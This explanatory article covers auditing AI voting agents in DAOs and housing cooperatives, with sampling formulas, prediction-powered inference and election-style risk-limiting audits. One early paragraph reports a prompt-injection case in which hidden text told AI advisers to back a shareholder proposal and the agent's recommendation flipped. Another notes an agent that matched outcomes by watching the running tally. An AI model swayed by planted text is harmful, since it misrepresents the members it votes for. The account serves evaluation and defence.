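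A shared agent can't represent members who disagree. Suppose members delegate 1,000 tokens to it, with the holders of 600 tokens supporting a proposal and the holders of 400 opposing it, while holders of another 300 tokens vote no themselves. If accurate personal agents voted for the delegating members instead, the proposal would fail by 700 votes to 600. If the shared agent votes yes with all 1,000 tokens, the proposal passes by 1,000 to 300.

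In other systems, agents follow rules set by the token holder or the organisation. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of the UOMI Network, where agents vote on behalf of token holders according to rules recorded on the blockchain. Anyone who can read the rules can check whether an agent followed them, but this check doesn't show whether the rules express what the holder wants.

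Many DAOs publish each account's past votes, which helps testers. A tester could have an agent vote on old proposals for a member who had voted on them personally, as long as the agent could not see that member's votes or the results. The study of DAO-AI, the agent that agreed so closely with past outcomes, was a different kind of test. *DAO-AI* reports that the agent was told to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and that it could see how the voting had developed. An agent that can see which side is ahead can match the result without knowing what any member wants.

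Human delegates are the natural comparison for AI agents, since they may also represent members badly. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) proposes using forum discussions and past votes to measure how well delegates' interests match those of token holders. It points out that Tally, a common delegation website, sorts delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, which does little to help members find someone who shares their views.

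Tests on old proposals would still miss a newer danger, text written to manipulate AI agents, because people wrote those proposals for human readers. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist's agent correctly recommended voting against a shareholder proposal. He then added an instruction to the text, invisible to people, for AI advisers to support it, and the agent changed its recommendation. Another agent, which he built to copy the voting adviser ISS, was harder to sway, but it reversed its position on a different proposal after he added a visible section in which he claimed that major investors supported it.

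The systems differ in how much of the evidence for a proper check already exists:

| System | What determines the vote | Record available | What a check still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | Each user's own agent | Opinions, rankings and edits | Users' own rankings of the statements |
| Proxy IQ | Portfolio managers with AI recommendations | J.P. Morgan's votes and policies | Clients' views on the same proposals, and the AI's recommendations |
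| iconik | Rules based on the investor's policy | Outcomes reported to the investor | Votes the investor makes before seeing the engine's choice |
| DeGov | One shared agent per organisation | Votes and reasons | Each delegating member's own vote |
| Vanguard, without AI | A policy the investor picks | Choices by policy and age | Investors' views on individual proposals |

### Do people want AI representatives?

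People seem more willing to let AI help them decide than to let it decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so their reluctance is partly about letting anyone else decide, whether a person or an AI.

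More people accepted AI for narrower tasks. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place. While 38% wanted AI to look for common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policy or rules on what it found. Habermolt's users therefore probably accept more delegation than most people would.

The survey did not aim to represent any country's population. In the sample, 67% were under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants online, so people who rarely use the internet may feel differently. The answers also concern AI representatives in general, and people might change their minds after using one. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants who had both spoken for themselves and used an agent still preferred speaking for themselves, but the gap was modest.

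A procedure can represent people accurately without their accepting it. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of the survey's respondents said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Low and Duys likewise acknowledge that learning what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

Members' acceptance of an agent doesn't show that it is accurate. If 90 of the cooperative's 100 members authorise their agents to vote on the renovation, the board has good evidence that members accept the arrangement, but it doesn't know how many of those agents will vote as their members would. To find out, the board has to ask members for their own votes, separately from asking for permission.

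## A test that a community could run

A board can learn most of what it needs to know by asking a random sample of members to vote. Asking every member would make the agents largely unnecessary. Suppose a larger cooperative has 2,000 members, and their agents have approved a renovation by 1,060 votes to 940, or 53%. The procedure below combines held-out ballots, retests and reruns to check that result.

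### The procedure

1. Before the agents vote, the board publishes the reference preference, the voting rule and the pass mark. Here the reference is each member's vote after reading a summary that both sides have approved.
2. The agents vote, and the board locks their ballots.
3. The board draws a random sample of members in public.
4. The sampled members read the summary and vote, without seeing their agents' ballots or notes.
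5. Two weeks later, 100 of them vote again on the same question.
6. A tester reruns all 2,000 agents, first with reworded instructions and then on a different language model.
7. The tester estimates the result from the members' direct ballots under the agreed rule, then under any other rules the board would accept as fair.
8. The tester reports the group errors.

A simple pass mark uses the 95% confidence interval for the share of members who would vote yes. If the whole interval is above 50%, the result stands. Otherwise, all 2,000 members vote. The board has to set this rule in advance, because once an estimate of 51% is public, supporters will want to go by the estimate and opponents by the interval.

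The board also has to say whose votes the result should match. Agents vote on behalf of all 2,000 members, but perhaps only 900 would have voted in person, and those 900 may want something different from the rest.

Nobody should be able to rig the draw. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes how auditors in Merced County, California, checked a 2011 election. The four people present each contributed two digits to the number that started a random number generator. The auditors had already published the software's reading of every ballot, so observers could confirm that the readings didn't change during the audit.

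### How many members to ask

Suppose the board wants to know the members' yes share to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of ballots depends on the variance, a measure of how much answers differ from one member to the next:

Ballots needed = 1.96² × variance / 0.03²

For yes-or-no votes the variance is *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the yes share, and it is never more than 0.25. Using 0.25 gives about 1,067 ballots. The formula assumes an unlimited membership, but 1,067 people would be more than half of this cooperative, and sampling such a large share reduces the uncertainty. Dividing 1,067 by 1 + 1,067/2,000 corrects for this and gives 696.

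The agents' ballots can reduce the number further. The board already knows how all 2,000 agents voted, so it only has to estimate how far their total is from the members'. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the tester calculates:

Estimated yes share = agents' yes share + average of (member's ballot − agent's ballot)

Each difference is 0 if the two agree, +1 if the agent wrongly voted no, and −1 if it wrongly voted yes. If *d* is the share of ballots on which they disagree and *b* is the average difference, the variance of the differences is *d* − *b*². If agents err on 15% of ballots, equally often in each direction, *b* is zero and the variance is 0.15. The board then needs about 640 direct ballots, or 485 after the correction.

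This method saves ballots only if the differences between agents' and members' votes vary less than the members' votes do, that is, if *d* − *b*² is smaller than *y*(1 − *y*). When members are evenly divided and the agents' errors favor neither side, the limit is 25% disagreement. Agents like those in the Stanford class, which disagreed with their students on 38% of votes, would raise the number of ballots needed to 896, so the board would do better to ignore the agents.

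Suppose the board samples 485 members and finds that 55 agents wrongly voted yes and 18 wrongly voted no. The error rate is still 15%, but the agents overstated support by 37 votes in the sample, or 7.6 points. The estimated yes share is 45.4%, with an interval from 42.4% to 48.3%, so all 2,000 members have to vote.

With a margin of error of 3 points, the interval would be entirely above 50% only about half the time, even if the agents' total of 53% were exactly right. To have an 80% chance of confirming a correct total of 53%, the board would need a sample of about 790 members, or about 1,040 if it ignored the agents.

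The board may also want a pass mark for the agents. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. Agents pass such a test only if the data show that their lean is within the margin. Failing to find a lean isn't enough, because a tiny sample would almost never reveal one. With 485 ballots and a margin of 3 points, the observed lean would have to be below about half a point. Agents with no lean would pass only about a quarter of the time, and giving them an 80% chance of passing would take about 830 ballots.

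### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long known the method above as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. The method uses a few trusted measurements to estimate the error in many machine-learning predictions, then corrects for it. Poor predictions widen the confidence intervals, but the intervals remain valid as long as the prediction system did not learn from those measurements.

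Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example from the Amazon, where reliable labels for deforestation come largely from field visits. To show that deforestation had occurred, researchers would need 35 labelled parcels of land without predictions, and 21 with predictions based on satellite images. When Angelopoulos and colleagues substituted a cruder model, the number rose to 40, more than researchers would need without predictions. They also derived the 25% limit, and showed that it falls when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of members are on one side, and agents misread both sides at the same rate, the method helps only when the error rate is below about 9.5%.

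Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, to avoid this loss:

Estimated yes share = sampled members' yes share + λ × (yes share of all agents − yes share of the sampled members' agents)

A weight of 0 ignores the agents, and a weight of 1 gives the simple method. When the agents' total covers the whole membership, the best weight is the covariance between members' and agents' ballots divided by the variance of the agents' ballots. (The formula in *PPI++* also adjusts for having predictions on only a limited separate sample.) If members are evenly divided and agents err equally often in both directions, the best weight is one minus twice the error rate. This table gives the corrected number of ballots for a margin of 3 points:

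| Agents' error rate | Ignoring the agents | Simple method | Best weight | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 696 | 485 | 0.70 | 428 |
| 38% | 696 | 896 | 0.24 | 669 |

The weighted version is never worse than ignoring the agents if the tester knows the best weight, but in practice the tester has to estimate it, usually from the same few ballots. *PPI++* claimed that its intervals "always improve" on those from direct measurements alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that this can fail in small samples. For data that follow a bell curve, the weighted version improves on direct measurements alone only if the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of direct measurements. With 50 ballots, that threshold is about 0.14. The formula for yes-or-no votes is more complicated, but this one is a useful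 rule of thumb.

Using the same ballots to set the weight and to make the estimate can also produce intervals that are too narrow. In one test on protein data with 20 measurements, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues analyse a remedy in which the tester uses one half of the sample to set the weight, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. With 50 ballots, this raises the required correlation to about 0.21. The agents in the table with a 38% error rate would barely exceed that, with a correlation of 0.24.

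An easier option for a cooperative that votes often is to take the weight from earlier audits, because the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen before the new ballots come in.

### What election auditors do

Election officials face a similar problem when they check a machine's count against paper ballots. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes that the US National Academy of Sciences and the American Statistical Association recommend risk-limiting audits. In such an audit, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when the announced winner lost.

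In the cooperative, the agents' count corresponds to the machine count, members' own votes to the paper ballots, and a vote of all 2,000 members to the full hand count.

Lindeman and Stark describe a version that needs only a calculator. Suppose the announced winner has 60%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.18 for every sampled vote for the winner and by 0.82 for every vote against. These multipliers are twice 59% and twice 41%, which allows for the announced share being a point too high. If the score passes 9.9, the audit stops and the result stands, with a risk limit of 10%. If it falls below 0.011, officials count all the votes. Fourteen sampled votes in a row for the winner would be enough to stop the audit.

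This audit takes about 120 ballots on average when the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. *DiffSum* (2015) approximates the number as 2 ln(1/risk limit)/margin², where the margin is the winner's lead. At 53%, the lead is 6 points (0.06), which gives about 1,280 ballots. The procedure can draw the same person twice, so 1,280 draws would reach about 945 different members.

That is more than the 790 in the fixed sample, but the auditor may check the score after every ballot. If a board used an ordinary confidence interval and kept adding members to the sample until the interval excluded 50%, it would confirm wrong results too often.

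A second kind of audit compares each paper ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. It usually needs far fewer ballots, especially when the lead is small. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), halving the lead doubles the sample for this kind of audit but quadruples it for the first kind. With a lead of 6 points and no errors in the sample, Lindeman and Stark's rule would stop the audit after 80 ballots.

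The rule works for scanners, which should almost never credit a vote to the wrong candidate, but not for agents. Each wrong yes vote by an agent would add about 117 ballots to the number that must be checked, and each wrong no vote would remove about 103. If agents err on 7.5% of ballots in each direction, that number grows by about 105 for every 100 ballots checked, so the audit would usually end in a full vote. The difference estimator makes the same comparison but still works when errors are frequent.

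All these audits assume that the paper records are sound. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) therefore pairs them with compliance audits, which check registration records, the number of ballots and their storage. The cooperative would need to confirm that its membership list is complete and that the sampled members filled in their own ballots. A member who asks a chatbot how to vote on the renovation would make the agents look more accurate than they are.

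### Finding the fault

If the result fails, the other steps help to locate the cause:

| Finding | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Members often change their own votes on the retest | The reference preference is not firm | Ask again, with more time or clearer material |
| Rewording the instructions changes the agents' total | The instructions | Choose the wording on old proposals and test it on new ones |
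| A different model changes the total | A lean in at least one of the models | Compare each model's errors with the direct ballots |
| The same agents err in every rerun | The interview or stored notes, or a lean that the models share | Interview some members again and rerun their agents |
| Ballots match before agents talk but not after | The discussion | Have agents vote without it |
| The total is right but a group's share is wrong | Errors that offset one another | Study that group's interviews and the facts in its profiles |
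| Members' own ballots elect different plans under different rules | The choice of rule | Keep the rule agreed in advance, and debate it before the next vote |

Rerunning the agents takes none of the members' time, so the tester can do it for everyone. Suppose 53% of the agents vote yes originally, 52% with reworded instructions and 46% on another model. The result then depends on the choice of model, which the members never voted on. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) warns that when several voters delegate to one model, a single failure or bias affects all their votes. A rerun that gives the same total is weaker evidence, because different models can share a bias.

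If the retest shows that 23% of members change their own votes within two weeks, agents that match 85% of ballots are close to the best anyone could build, and new interviews would probably not help much. With 100 people in the retest, the margin of error on that 23% would be about 8 points.

Measuring the error for each group takes a larger sample than measuring the total error. If 400 members live on top floors, a sample of 485 will include about 97 of them, and the margin for their group error will be nearly 7 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take ballots from 246 of the 400. The board can sample that group more heavily, as long as it weights each group by its share of the membership when estimating the total error.

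To compare rules, the sampled members have to rank the available plans and also vote yes or no. Each comparison between two plans is then a yes-or-no question, and the same arithmetic applies. Instant runoff is harder because a small error in an early round can change which plan drops out. Lindeman and Stark noted in 2012 that even calculating the winning margin was difficult under that rule.

### What the direct ballots measure

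Criterion validity, one of several kinds of validity, is how well a measure agrees with an accepted outside standard. If the agents' votes match 85% of members' direct ballots, that is evidence of criterion validity, with the direct ballots as the standard.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure, which here is what members want for their building. Agents and members could agree on every ballot without their votes showing what members want. If the summary plays down the monthly charge, for example, both might vote yes, and members might be dismayed when the first bill arrives.

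Convergent validity is whether different measures of the same thing agree. The sampled members could vote on the renovation and, on another page, state the largest monthly increase they would accept. If the renovation costs 40 euros a month, a member who votes yes but sets a limit of 25 euros has given conflicting answers. If many members do this, the board should fix its questions before it blames the agents.

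An agent that matched members' votes on past proposals may not match them on the next one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise research that checks a model against people on some questions, then uses the model alone on others. Even a model with high accuracy can bias the results, because its errors may be related to whatever the researcher wants to measure. They cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They recommend collecting some human answers in each study and using them to correct the model's answers. For a cooperative, this means sampling direct ballots on every important vote.

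### Members who don't answer

The calculations assume that everyone in the sample votes, but members can refuse. Suppose the board invites 808 members and 485 answer, a response rate of 60%. If support for the renovation is 46% among those who answer and 56% among those who don't, the true share is 50%, but the direct ballots show 46%. Inviting more people would not remove this error if the response rate stayed the same.

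This problem affects the difference estimator less, because the board has the agents' ballots for the members who didn't answer. The estimate is biased only if the agents' average error differs between members who answer and those who don't. If agents overstate support by 7.6 points among members who answer and 2.6 points among the rest, the estimate is 2 points too low. There is good reason to expect some difference, since members who ignore the audit may also have rushed their interviews, which would probably make their agents less accurate than the audit suggests.

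The board should therefore concentrate on reaching a smaller sample properly. It could pick 50 non-responders at random, visit them, and weight their answers to represent all non-responders. It should also publish the response rate and compare how the agents of responders and non-responders voted. If the agents voted differently, the two groups probably have different views, but similar votes would not prove that the agents were equally accurate for both groups.

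### Stakes and the effect of being asked

People may answer a practice vote carelessly, or choose the generous option because the vote has no consequences. The simplest remedy is to count the sampled members' ballots in place of their agents' ballots, though this alone would not correct the result. In the earlier example, replacing 485 agents' ballots removes a net 37 yes votes, and the renovation still passes with 51.2%, although estimated support among all members is 45.4%. The sampled members' ballots matter mainly because a failed audit leads to a full vote.

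Asking members can also change their views, because the sampled members read the summary and think about the renovation, while most others don't. If the board chose informed preferences as its reference, it wanted to measure these considered views, and the sample shows how the whole membership would vote if asked the same way. If it chose raw preferences, it should ask without supplying the summary.

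Repeated audits may also change members' opinions, because those who have taken part before may follow the cooperative's affairs more closely. If the draws are random, the tester can compare their votes with those of first-time participants. A clear gap would suggest this effect.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Agents save less work if members have to vote to check them. An audit of 485 members involves about a quarter of the cooperative. If the cooperative held 20 votes a year and audited each one, each member would vote directly about five times instead of 20.

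Small rotating audits take less of members' time. If the board samples 50 members for each of 20 votes, it collects 1,000 direct ballots a year, and each member can expect a request about once every two years. A single audit of 50 has a margin of nearly 11 points, so it can't confirm a 53% result, but it is often enough to confirm a lopsided one. If the agents vote 70% yes and members' direct ballots split the same way, the risk-limiting audit needs about 29 ballots on average. The board can start every audit with 50 members and sample more only when the evidence is weak, if it uses the sequential rule from the start.

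Over a year, the small audits would also show whether the agents lean towards yes or no overall. If errors are independent, 1,000 ballots are enough to estimate the average lean to within about 2.4 points. The average could hide a lean towards yes on repairs and towards no on parking, so the tester should report the results by topic as well. The audits would supply the weight for the next estimate.

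How many direct ballots the community can avoid therefore depends on how often its votes are close. A cooperative whose members mostly agree could check its agents with few direct ballots, but one that regularly splits 53 to 47 would need so many that it might as well let everyone vote on the important questions and keep the agents for minor ones.

### Bargains and written statements

When agents bargain, there is no direct ballot to compare with the deal. Before the negotiation, the tester therefore has to record what each sampled member wants, including the worst deal they would accept, how much each issue matters to them and which decisions need their approval. Afterwards, each member ranks the actual deal among several other outcomes that had been possible, including no deal, without knowing which one the agent obtained. Rerunning the negotiation with other models shows how much the choice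 of model affected the terms.

Agents that bargain together produce one shared result, as in the Stanford legislature, so the tester should sample whole negotiations. If 240 members bargain in 60 groups of four, the audit has 60 separate outcomes, not 240.

For a written statement, the test can compare outcomes, as Jarrett and colleagues recommend. The system would write one statement from members' own comments and another from their agents' comments. The same members would then rate both without knowing which was which. If ratings run from 1 to 7 and the difference between a member's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, 100 members would be enough to estimate the average gap to within 0.3 points. Members should also rate a statement that the model wrote without reading any comments, in case all three are equally vague. The ratings can also show how many factions each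 statement covers.

The difference estimator works here too. An AI judge could predict how each of the 2,000 members would rate the statement, and the sampled members' own ratings would correct the average prediction. The tester should also ask the sampled members which plan they think the statement supports, since high ratings can hide disagreement about what to do.
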